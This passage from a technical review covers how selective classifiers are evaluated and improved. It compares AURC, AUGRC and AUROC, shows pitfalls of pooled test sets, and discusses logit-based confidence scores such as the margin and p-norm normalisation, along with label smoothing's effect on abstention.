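Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to averaging selective risk over all thresholds. They consider selective risk the right measure for a chosen threshold, because it gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, but they argue that the average gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. If the classifier's most confident answer is wrong, the risk is 100% when it accepts one image and at least 50% when it accepts two, and the error remains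 in every larger accepted set.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derived the exact weights in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. In a large test set, an error that scores higher than a fraction $G$ of the images has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, and these weights average 1.

Traub and colleagues' alternative replaces selective risk with generalised risk, which counts accepted errors as a share of all images instead of a share of the accepted ones. Its area, the AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and accuracy $a$:

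$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC is the chance that a randomly drawn image is misclassified and also has a higher score than a second random image. An error's weight in AUGRC rises linearly with its rank. The table scales both sets of weights to an average of 1.

| Position of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| More confident than 99.9% of images | 6.9 | 2.0 |
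| More confident than 99% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| More confident than 90% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| More confident than 50% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| More confident than 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Their main practical example compares two methods on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The method with both higher accuracy and higher AUROC had the worse AURC. It made 446 errors, but its four most confident errors caused the first four peaks in its risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. The most confident errors of both methods were on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. This is also a serious problem on ImageNet, because its labels are incomplete.

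Traub and colleagues also ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of them when AUGRC replaced AURC. The rankings were stable when they resampled the test images 500 times, so the changes are not just noise. These changes show that the choice of metric matters, but not which metric is right. If a user plans to answer on only the most confident tenth of images, an error among them is worse than an error near the middle of the confidence ranking, and AUGRC gives that difference much less weight than AURC does.

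Later papers have answered parts of this case. Zhou and colleagues describe the criticism but keep AURC, which they show to be the ordinary error rate reweighted towards confident errors. They also prove that estimates from a finite sample, though biased in general, converge on the true value. These results make AURC a coherent quantity to estimate, but they don't show that its weights are the ones a user would want. Jiang and colleagues point out a limit of AUGRC. When two scores are used with the same predictions, accuracy is equal, so AUGRC always ranks them the same way as AUROC, and reporting both adds nothing to the comparison.

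AUGRC also barely separates good orderings from random ones when accuracy is very low. At 98% error, a perfect ordering has an AUGRC of 0.480 and a random one 0.490, an even narrower range than AURC's.

All of these metrics treat every error as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves that two systems have the same AURC if their right and wrong answers fall at the same positions in the confidence ranking, even if one makes its more serious mistakes with more confidence. The same holds for any metric that uses only the sequence of right and wrong answers. A classifier that confidently mistakes a Persian cat for a candle therefore scores no worse than one that just as confidently confuses two breeds of terrier.

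### Coverage at a fixed accuracy

Users often require an accuracy $\tau$ and want to know what fraction of images the classifier can answer on while meeting it. This is the largest coverage at which accuracy among accepted predictions is at least $\tau$. It is easy to interpret and can compare classifiers whose curves cross, but it describes only one point on each curve.

A selective classification result should be reported next to the best value possible given the classifier's overall accuracy. Jiang and colleagues find this limit with a counting argument. A confidence score only chooses which answers to keep, so a classifier with overall accuracy $p$ can reach accuracy $\tau$ on at most a share $p/\tau$ of the images, or on all of them if $p$ is at least $\tau$. In their study of rare diseases, eight small language models ranked the correct diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of the rarest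 cases. If the models had answered only a tenth of those cases, even a perfect confidence score could not have made them more than 46% accurate.

In Cattelan and Silva's ImageNet-V2 test, a ResNet-50 abstained until it regained its clean accuracy of 80.8%. They ran the same test on ImageNet-C, averaging the results over 15 types of corruption at each level. The table shows their results for MSP after temperature scaling tuned on clean images, along with the ceiling calculated from the accuracies.

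| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet-C, level 1 | 67.8% | 73.0% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 55.9% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-C, level 3 | 49.8% | 40.9% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet-C, level 4 | 37.9% | 24.7% | 46.9% |

The target becomes harder to meet when wrong answers are more common, even if the score sorts right from wrong answers equally well. At the accuracies of levels 1 and 4, the invented score with a constant AUROC of 0.80 would drop from 67% coverage to 25%. The observed fall in coverage, from 87% of the ceiling at level 1 to 53% at level 4, therefore does not by itself show a loss of sorting ability.

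Comparing scores at the same corruption level avoids this difficulty. At level 2, coverage was 52.3% with ordinary MSP and 58.6% with the largest logit after a rescaling step. The predictions were the same, so the gain must come from ordering them better.

All these coverages are best cases, because finding them takes the shifted images' labels.

### Pure and mixed test sets

A pure test set contains only shifted images, while a mixed one also includes clean images. The same score can give very different results on the two, because separating shifted images from clean ones also improves the results on a mixed set.

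Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors on 100 clean images and 70 errors on 100 sketches. Its confidence score orders the images at random within each group but places every clean image above every sketch. Within either group the score is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. The pooled set has 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones, which make 9,900 pairs:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Pairs with the right answer higher |
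|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1,600 | 800 |
| Clean | Sketch | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Sketch | Clean | 600 | 0 |
| Sketch | Sketch | 2,100 | 1,050 |

The right answer has the higher confidence score in 7,450 pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. The pooled NAURC is 0.47, although it is 1 within each group. All the apparent skill comes from distinguishing sketches, on which the classifier is usually wrong, from the other images.

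Pooling can also make a good confidence score look bad. If a score ranks all correct predictions above all incorrect ones within each group, but ranks every sketch above every clean image, its pooled AUROC is 0.43, which is worse than random guessing.

Pooled AUROC also depends on the mixing proportions. With 900 clean images and 100 sketches, and the same error rates and orderings as in the table, it falls from 0.75 to 0.62. A figure for "ImageNet plus ImageNet-R" therefore means little without the number of images from each. Heng and Soh's results for CLIP on pooled clean images and renditions should be read with those proportions in mind.

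A mixed set is appropriate if a classifier will receive photographs and sketches together and apply one threshold to both, because it tests whether the classifier rejects more of the sketches, as it should. A pure set is appropriate for testing whether the classifier's scores separate its correct predictions on sketches from its mistakes. Mixed sets also require scores on a common scale. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides its images into five parts, uses a differently calibrated model for each, and warns that the AURC for the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs.

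### When a comparison survives a change in the mix

If one score beats another on clean images and on every shifted set, it is tempting to conclude that it will win on any mixture of them. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, proved that this doesn't follow. They hold the images and scores within each group fixed and change only the groups' shares $q_1, \dots, q_K$. The difference between two scores' AUROCs is then

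$$\Delta(q) = \frac{\sum_{g,h} q_g\, q_h\, B_{gh}}{p(q)\,(1-p(q))}$$

where $p(q)$ is the overall error rate. The terms $B_{gg}$ come from comparing images within a group, and the terms $B_{gh}$ from comparing images in different groups. A score can win every within-group comparison and still lose overall because of the cross-group terms.

Their core theorem is that checking smaller mixtures is not enough either. For any number of groups $K$ and any smaller number $m$, there are two scores where one is better on every mixture of up to $m$ groups but worse on an equal mixture of all $K$. In their example with three groups, half of the predictions in each group are wrong. Score A orders the predictions within each group perfectly, but ranks all of one group above all of the next. Its AUROC is 1.00 on a single group and at least 0.75 on any mixture of two, but only 0.67 on an equal mixture of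 all three. Score B has an AUROC of 0.71 on any mixture. They also prove that checking every mixture is computationally hard in general, although it is manageable for a few groups.

Movahhedrad and colleagues examined how often this happens in practice by testing a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with 15 types of artificial corruption at three severities. Error rates ranged from 24.7% under mild brightness changes to 93.0% under severe impulse noise, so a change in the mix of corruptions could have mattered a great deal. They compared four confidence scores: MSP, the logit margin, softmax entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and the log-sum-exp of the logits, a smooth version of the largest logit. Comparing each pair of scores at each severity gave 18 comparisons. They picked the winners on 316 images and checked them on a separate 342.

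| How they grouped the corruptions | Won in every group | Certified for all mixtures | Unresolved | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four families (noise, blur, weather, digital) | 15 of 18 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifteen separate types | 14 of 18 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

A win is "certified" if there is a proof that the winner does at least as well as its rival on every possible mixture of the groups in the second set of images. The one reversal was between the logit margin and log-sum-exp at the highest severity, where the original winner trailed by at least 0.05 AUROC on the worst mixture found.

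These results are encouraging for simple scores computed from a network's logits, but they cover only one network. The certificates apply to those 342 images under known corruptions, so they don't extend to sketches or to corruptions outside the test. Reversals were far more common in the same paper's study of a language model, Stable LM 2 12B, on four question-answering tasks. Of 239 comparisons in which one uncertainty score won on all four tasks, 66 reversed under some mixture. Each of the 66 reversed in some mixture of only two tasks, so testing every pair of groups at many proportions is a sensible first check, though the theorem shows it can't guarantee the result.

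The same reasoning applies to AUGRC, because both scores have the same accuracy on any given mixture, and when accuracy is equal AUGRC ranks scores exactly as AUROC does. The reasoning doesn't automatically apply to AURC or NAURC.

### The minimum to report

Accuracy, AUROC and NAURC are enough to recover most of the other summaries. Accuracy gives the perfect ordering's AURC, NAURC then gives AURC and excess AURC, and AUROC with accuracy gives AUGRC. A report on abstention under shift should give at least the following:

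- **The test set.** Its version, the number of images, the list of classes the network could choose from, and the numbers of right and wrong answers.
- **AUROC and NAURC for each confidence score.** Separate figures for the shifted images and for clean images from the same classes.
- **Selective risk at a few fixed coverages.** For example 25%, 50% and 75%, or preferably the whole curve, so that crossings are visible.
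- **Coverage at a stated accuracy.** The ceiling $p/\tau$ belongs beside it.
- **The mix, if there is one.** The number of images from each source, with results for each source as well as for the pool.
- **Uncertainty.** Intervals for the differences between scores, from resampling the images. All altered copies of one image should stay together in the resampling, because they are not independent evidence.
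- **The result at a threshold fixed in advance.** The coverage and selective risk on shifted images when the threshold comes from clean images alone.

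## Choosing a confidence score from the classifier's outputs

Anyone who can run a trained classifier can usually read its logits, so the easiest way to improve abstention is to compute a different confidence score from them. This changes which inputs the classifier rejects first, but not its predictions or overall accuracy.

### Five scores from the same logits

An image's logits, sorted from highest to lowest, are $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge z_{(K)}$, and its softmax probabilities are $p_k$. The table lists the five most common scores and their values for three sets of logits.

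| Score | Formula | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 14, 12, 11 | Logits 8, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.11 |
| Maximum logit | $z_{(1)}$ | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Energy | $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | 4.17 | 14.17 | 8.02 |
| Logit margin | $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Negative entropy is high when one class dominates. Energy is another name for the log-sum-exp of the logits.

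The second set of logits is the first with 10 added to each. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so MSP and entropy don't change, and neither does the margin. The maximum logit and energy both rise by 10. Networks are normally trained only through their softmax outputs, and Cattelan and Silva point out that this leaves the overall level of the logits arbitrary. If that level varies arbitrarily from image to image, it changes how the maximum logit and energy rank the images, but doesn't affect the rankings from the other three scores.

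Energy has a further weakness, which follows from the identity

$$\ln \text{MSP} = z_{(1)} - \text{energy}$$

Higher logits for rival classes raise the energy, which lowers the MSP. If three classes tie at a logit of 4, the energy is 5.10, higher than the 4.17 of the clear-cut first example, although the logits don't favour any of the three. Energy was first used to detect images from unknown classes, where a high value suggests that the image belongs to some known class, but it doesn't show whether the predicted class is correct.

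### Why MSP depends on the scale of the logits

The last column of the table doubles the original logits. This changes every score, but it matters only if it changes the order of the images. The maximum logit and the margin both double, so the order stays the same under those scores, but it may change under MSP, entropy and energy.

Suppose image A has one competing class, with a logit 1 below the top logit, and image B has nine, each with a logit 2 below the top logit. The logits of all other classes are low enough to ignore.

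| Logits multiplied by | MSP of A | MSP of B | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 4 | 8 |

At the original scale, MSP ranks A well above B. At a scale of 2.2 the two score the same, and at 4 B scores higher. The margin ranks B higher at every scale.

The reason is that MSP adds up the contributions of all the rivals, and the scale decides how much a distant rival counts. Liang and colleagues worked out what happens as the scale $\lambda$ grows. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest term gives

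$$-\ln \text{MSP}(\lambda z) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{-\lambda (z_{(1)} - z_{(j)})}\Big) \approx e^{-\lambda (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})} \quad \text{for large } \lambda$$

because the closest rival's term shrinks more slowly than all the others. In the limit, MSP therefore orders images exactly as the logit margin does, and they prove the same for entropy. Their proof assumes that no two logits are equal. Image B breaks that assumption, but its nine tied rivals only multiply the last term by nine, and a wider gap eventually outweighs any fixed factor.

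At the other extreme, as the scale shrinks towards zero, every MSP approaches $1/K$, and the ordering approaches a ranking by the top logit minus the average of all $K$ logits. Increasing the scale thus shifts MSP from comparing the top logit with all classes equally to comparing it with only the runner-up.

Liang and colleagues call MSP's sensitivity to the scale of the logits disturbing, since a researcher could make MSP look better or worse just by changing that scale. They illustrate it with a linear classifier that makes the best possible predictions on four overlapping clouds of points in a plane, one per class. Multiplying the logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 left the predictions unchanged but gave four different risk-coverage curves for MSP, which moved closer to the margin's curve as the scale rose. When the classifier abstained on a fifth of the points, it rejected those near any boundary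 between two classes if it used the margin, but mostly those around the centre, where all four classes meet, if it used MSP.

This example shows that a badly scaled MSP is a poor score, but not that the margin is better than a well-scaled MSP. The clouds have a variance of 0.15 and centres at distance 1 from the origin, so the softmax gives the true probabilities when the logits are multiplied by 1/0.15, or about 6.7. At that scale Chow's rule applies, and no score can beat MSP on points from the same clouds. All four scales in the example were too low.

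The same reasoning applies to images A and B. If the probabilities at the original scale are correct, B has a 55% chance of being something else, and ranking it above A by margin is a mistake. If B's nine rival classes are an artefact of training and the image looks like none of them, the margin gives the right ranking. Whether real networks have such spurious rivals is an empirical question.

### The logit margin on recent networks

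LeCun and colleagues used the margin to decide which inputs to reject around 1990, in systems for reading handwritten digits. Liang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with recent, accurate networks, first on the 50,000 clean images and then on those images pooled with 19 corrupted copies of each, at the middle severity of ImageNet-C. The table shows AURC in per cent for three of the networks. Every score in a column uses the same predictions, so differences in AURC within a column come only from how the scores order those predictions.

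| Score | EVA, clean | EVA, pooled | ConvNeXt, clean | ConvNeXt, pooled | ResNeXt, clean | ResNeXt, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.39 | 4.77 | 3.02 | 8.20 | 3.17 | 9.38 |
| MSP | 3.38 | 5.93 | 3.66 | 8.70 | 4.11 | 10.3 |
| Negative entropy | 4.04 | 7.00 | 4.19 | 9.54 | 5.37 | 12.2 |
| Maximum logit | 4.57 | 7.64 | 5.81 | 11.6 | 4.79 | 10.9 |
| Energy | 6.90 | 11.1 | 7.54 | 13.9 | 6.17 | 12.7 |

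The margin performs best in every column and energy performs worst. The scores differ most on the most confident predictions. Averaged over coverages up to 10%, EVA's selective risk on clean images was 3.20% with MSP and 0.16% with the margin. EVA classifies 88.8% of clean images correctly, but many of its mistakes have some of the highest MSP scores.

Liang and colleagues also tried a geometric margin, which first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the final layer. This division turns the logits into distances from the classifier's decision surfaces. The geometric margin performed almost the same as the plain margin.

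Their results favour the margin less clearly on other networks. They trained a ResNet-34 with an extra output that learns when to abstain. On ImageNet, the margin and MSP did about equally well for this network, and both beat the extra output. On two tasks outside ImageNet, wildlife photographs and product reviews, the margin was about level with MSP. The margin's advantage seems limited to particular networks, so it helps to look at a larger collection of them.

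### Accurate networks that rank their own errors badly

The first large survey, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), measured how well MSP orders the predictions of 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. The vision transformer ViT-L/16-384 had the best AUROC, at 0.885, and EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst.

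Galil and colleagues compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller transformer with lower accuracy and a worse AURC. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL never exceeded 95% under MSP. A user who needed very reliable answers would therefore have done better with ViT-B/32-SAM.

Larger networks did not reliably rank their errors better than smaller ones. AUROC rose with size and accuracy in one family of designs but fell with size in another. Galil and colleagues checked whether the amount of training data or the training settings explained the transformers' success, and found no clear answer. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, running each network 30 times with random units switched off and scoring the averaged output by its entropy. This consistently made abstention worse than plain MSP did.

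One cheap correction did help most networks, and it works by changing the scale of the logits.

### Temperature scaling and p-norm normalisation

Temperature scaling replaces each logit $z_k$ by $z_k/T$ before the softmax, with one temperature $T$ for all images. A temperature below 1 enlarges the logits and brings the ranking of images by MSP closer to their ranking by margin, while a temperature above 1 does the opposite. The maximum logit and the margin each rank the images in the same order at any temperature.

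The usual way of choosing $T$ is to minimise the negative log-likelihood on labelled images that the network did not train on:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}(z_i / T)$$

where $p_{y_i}$ is the probability given to the true class. This rewards honest probabilities and takes no direct account of ordering. Galil and colleagues found that it improved AUROC for most of their networks anyway, but that networks with a fitted temperature above 1 tended to get worse. The direction fits the limit result, since temperatures below 1 reduce the influence of distant rivals.

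Cattelan and Silva chose the temperature that gave the lowest AURC, which measures selective classification performance directly, instead of the highest likelihood. Over 84 ImageNet classifiers, the likelihood-based temperature cut the average calibration error from 0.131 to 0.030, while the AURC-based one cut it only to 0.104. But the AURC-based temperature was better for abstention. It lowered NAURC (AURC rescaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random) by an average of 0.058, compared with 0.037 for the likelihood-based one.

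Their other method gives each image its own scale. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the image's logits, divides by the size of the result, and takes the largest value:

$$s(x) = \frac{z_{(1)} - \mu}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the score doesn't depend on their scale. Subtracting the mean removes any arbitrary level. The one number left to choose is $p$. Writing $c_{(j)}$ for the logits after subtraction, with $c_{(1)}$ the largest, shows what it does:

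$$s(x) = \Big(1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} \Big|\frac{c_{(j)}}{c_{(1)}}\Big|^p\Big)^{-1/p}$$

Each class lowers the score according to the size of its logit relative to the top logit, raised to the power $p$. A large $p$ leaves some influence to classes with logits near the top one and almost removes the effect of the many classes with logits close to zero.

Suppose that after subtraction the top logit is 6, the second-highest is 4.8, and the other 998 are about 1 or −1. In the sum that determines MSP, the second class contributes $e^{-1.2}$, or 0.30, and the other 998 together contribute 3.8. MSP is only 0.20, almost entirely because of these 998 implausible classes. In the normalised score with $p = 5$, the second class contributes 0.33 to the sum and the other 998 together contribute 0.13.

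Cattelan and Silva found this pattern in a real network, EfficientNet-B3. Under MSP, the classes ranked 100th and below together counted twice as much as the second-ranked class. Normalisation reduced that to 0.024 times as much, and temperature scaling to 0.005. Normalisation usually does slightly better. Cattelan and Silva's explanation is that a temperature low enough to suppress the bottom classes may also suppress some of the plausible alternatives to the top class.

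### The repair on 84 classifiers

For each of the 84 classifiers, Cattelan and Silva tuned the scores on 5,000 clean images and measured NAURC on the other 45,000, repeating the split ten times. The table shows results for EfficientNet-V2-XL and for VGG16, an older and less accurate network for which MSP already works well.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
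| MSP, temperature chosen by likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature chosen by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| MSP after p-norm normalisation | 0.173 | 0.184 |
| Maximum logit after p-norm normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The normalised maximum logit cut EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC by 62% compared with MSP. It let the network classify 55.3% of the images at a 2% error rate, whereas with MSP the network never reached an error rate that low. Nearly all of the benefit came from the normalisation, since the plain maximum logit was the worst score in the table for this network.

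The margin and the normalised maximum logit both made VGG16's ordering worse, and the AURC-based temperature left it unchanged. AlexNet also did worse with the margin than with MSP (0.259 against 0.223), as did ViT-L/16-384, the winner of the earlier survey (0.154 against 0.147). These three networks are exceptions to the conclusion that Liang and colleagues drew from their own networks, that the margin does at least as well as softmax-based scores.

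The normalised maximum logit improved NAURC by more than 0.01 for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, keeping MSP was the sensible choice. The best methods helped the same networks by similar amounts, which suggests that they all correct the same fault.

When each network used its better confidence score, AURC depended almost entirely on accuracy. This changes the earlier survey's practical lesson, because there is little reason to choose a less accurate network for its more reliable MSP. A small correction to the score usually makes the more accurate network better at abstaining too.

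### The test on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C

Cattelan and Silva tested whether a confidence score tuned on clean images had overfit to them by applying it to ImageNet-V2 with the same settings. For all 84 classifiers, the gain over MSP on ImageNet-V2 was similar to the gain on clean images.

Even with the repaired scores, every network had a higher NAURC on V2 than on clean images, though the two were closely correlated (0.983). Cattelan and Silva attribute the increase to the fall in accuracy, because less accurate networks also have a higher NAURC on clean images and results for six networks on ImageNet-C follow the same trend. Measuring AUROC on V2 would have tested this more directly.

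The repaired score also helped the ResNet-50 that had to regain its clean accuracy of 80.8% by abstaining. Without abstaining, its accuracy was 69.8% on ImageNet-V2 and 58.9% on ImageNet-C at severity level 2. Its clean accuracy is higher than the 76% of the ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-R work because its training recipe is newer.

| Score | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy, V2 | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy, ImageNet-C level 2 |
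|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.2% | 52.3% |
| MSP, temperature chosen by AURC | 76.2% | 55.9% |
| Maximum logit after p-norm normalisation | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Perfect ordering | 86.3% | 72.9% |

On V2's 10,000 images, the repaired score allowed the classifier to answer about 240 more at the same accuracy, roughly a quarter of the gain a perfect ordering would give. That is a small improvement, given that the network's NAURC on clean images fell by almost half, from 0.32 to 0.17. The accuracy target is probably the reason. At 80.8%, almost one answer in five can be wrong, so the classifier has to reject only the quarter of images it is least confident about, while MSP's worst failures occur among the most confident answers. The repair would help more at a target of 95% or 98%.

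Finding these coverages requires labels for the shifted images. A user with only clean labels would choose a threshold that accepts every image, because the network already meets the target on clean images by answering everything, with 80.8% accuracy. On V2, the same threshold would also accept every image, but accuracy would be 69.8%, below the target.

The test therefore gives good evidence that the choice of score carries over to new photographs and to artificial corruption, but no evidence that a threshold does. Neither set contains drawings or images selected to mislead a network. Heng and Soh are among the few who have tested logit-based scores on such images, and their results bear on whether the best score on clean images stays best.

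### Underconfidence and label smoothing

Cattelan and Silva expected the problem to be overconfidence. A network can keep reducing its training loss on images it already classifies correctly by enlarging their logits, so unusually large logits might mark regions where it has overfitted. Dividing the logits by their norm would then lower the confidence scores of the predictions most likely to be wrong.

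Their measurements contradicted this. Networks that gave many images an MSP above 0.999 tended to have good orderings that no method improved. The networks that gained were underconfident, with MSPs too low for their accuracy. Similarly, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped the networks whose fitted temperature was below 1, which is a sign of underconfidence.

As likely causes, Cattelan and Silva named training methods that use soft labels. The most common is label smoothing. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest. Label smoothing with strength $\alpha$ asks for

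$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the training target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The network learns to give every class a little probability, whatever the image shows, which would produce the kind of spurious competing classes that distort MSP. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, was another suspected cause.

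The link between label smoothing and worse selective classification was at first only a suspicion, because the public networks differ in many ways besides their labels. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested it by training a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch. They changed only the smoothing strength $\alpha$ between runs and left out mixup and similar methods. Using maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score, they compared whole risk-coverage curves on 40,000 validation images, without choosing thresholds.

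Label smoothing slightly lowered the risk at high coverage. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon became worse than the ordinary ones, and stronger smoothing made them worse still. When at most 1% of accepted answers could be wrong, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero. The same thing happened with networks trained to label each pixel of street scenes. One smoothed network labelled part of a pavement as road with high confidence, while the ordinary network made the same error with much lower confidence.

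The result is odd at first sight. If a network learned the smoothed targets perfectly, a class with true probability $q$ would get $0.9q + 0.0001$, and the images would keep exactly the same order. Xia and colleagues trace the damage to images that the network has not learned perfectly. When the label agrees with the network's prediction, smoothing lowers the target for the top class from 1 to 0.9001. When the label disagrees, it raises that class's target from 0 to 0.0001. Averaged over the possible labels of an image, the extra downward push on the top logit is

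$$\alpha\Big(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong. For a prediction that is 95% likely to be right, the push is 0.095, and for one that is 30% likely to be right it is 0.030. Training thus holds back the logits of good answers about three times as hard as those of bad ones, and some of the bad ones end up ranked above the good.

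Xia and colleagues describe the outcome as overconfidence, meaning that wrong answers rank too high relative to the others, while Cattelan and Silva describe it as underconfidence, meaning that the probabilities are too low overall. The two descriptions are compatible because a smoothed network can have both faults.

Normalising the logits after training recovered most of the selective classification performance lost to label smoothing. It lowers the confidence of predictions with unusually large top logits. In a network trained with label smoothing, these predictions are more often wrong answers whose logits training failed to reduce.

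This is strong evidence that label smoothing can break MSP, since nothing else varied between the runs. It is weaker evidence about how many of the 58 improvable networks are improvable because of label smoothing. Xia and colleagues checked how the networks that did badly in the earlier surveys were trained, and found that many had used label smoothing, which is so routine on ImageNet that some papers don't mention it. But those networks often used mixup and other methods as well.

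Soft labels aren't always harmful. Galil and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a network on soft labels taken from another network's output probabilities, improved AUROC more than any other training method they examined. Distillation probably works better than label smoothing because its targets vary with the image. An ambiguous photograph gets a more even target than a clear one, whereas label smoothing always spreads the same amount of probability over all classes.

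### Tuning the score in practice

Tuning the confidence score takes few labelled images. The table shows the average gain in NAURC over MSP across the 84 classifiers for different numbers of clean tuning images. Gains below 0.01 count as zero, on the assumption that a tester would keep MSP for those classifiers.

| Score | 5,000 images | 1,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit after p-norm normalisation | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
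| MSP after p-norm normalisation | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| MSP, temperature chosen by AURC | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Logit margin | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The normalised maximum logit has only one parameter to tune, $p$, so it loses almost no performance when tuned on 500 images, one for every two classes. The best $p$ was usually 5 or 6 for the networks that improved, and fixing it at 5 for all of them gave an average gain of 0.068. With $p = 2$, which gives the ordinary length of a vector, the gain was only 0.015.

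A tester can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Set aside at least 500 labelled clean images that the network did not train on.
2. Compute the AURC of MSP and of the normalised maximum logit for each whole-number $p$ from 1 to 10.
3. Keep the best normalised score if it improves NAURC by more than 0.01, and otherwise keep MSP.
4. Fix the choice before looking at any shifted images.

The third step matters as much as the normalisation, because a network like VGG16 gets worse without it. *ShiftGuard* (2026) likewise notes that simple confidence scores are hard to beat on well-trained classifiers and that the outcome depends on the classifier and the score.

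If a service returns only probabilities, the tester can still use the method. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant for each image, and subtracting their mean removes it. But the probabilities need enough decimal places, because rounding the smallest ones to zero makes their logarithms infinite.

For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the tester should remove the logits of the 800 unused classes before normalising, because the mean and norm depend on which classes are included. For the same reason, the tester should choose $p$ using clean images scored with the same 200 classes as the test set.

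## Adding information from the classifier's internal features

Scores computed from the logits use only the classifier's final output. ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, first represents an image as a vector $h$ of 768 numbers, called features. The final layer converts $h$ into 1,000 logits through $z = Wh + b$, and MSP reduces the logits to one number. Two images can therefore have the same MSP of 0.9 even if one has features similar to those of many images the network classified correctly and the other has features unlike any of them. If mistakes are more common among images of the second kind, a score that uses the features can catch some that MSP misses.

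*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes this compression in terms of gradients. At any given image, small changes in the features alter MSP along one particular direction but leave it almost the same along the other 767. This is true of any single-number score, even a perfect one, so it doesn't prove that MSP misses anything useful. Some networks also lose information before the softmax. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and only 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions in its feature space have no effect on the logits.

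### Distances in feature space

The simplest way to use the features is to measure how far an image lies from the training images. Mahalanobis distance does this with one average feature vector $\mu_i$ per class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features normally vary around those averages:

$$M^2(h) = \min_i\,(h-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_i)$$

Dividing by the normal variation gives unusual deviations more weight. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to $M^2$ in the first feature and 100 in the second.

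Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from an image's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image, where $k$ might be 50. It makes no assumption about how each class's features are distributed. In both cases, a selective classifier would accept the images with the smallest distances.

Both distances depend on the features the network has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats. Irrelevant feature directions also make detection worse. On networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average.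 However, choosing those directions required examples of the unknown images, and directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

### Why detectors of unknown classes miss mistakes

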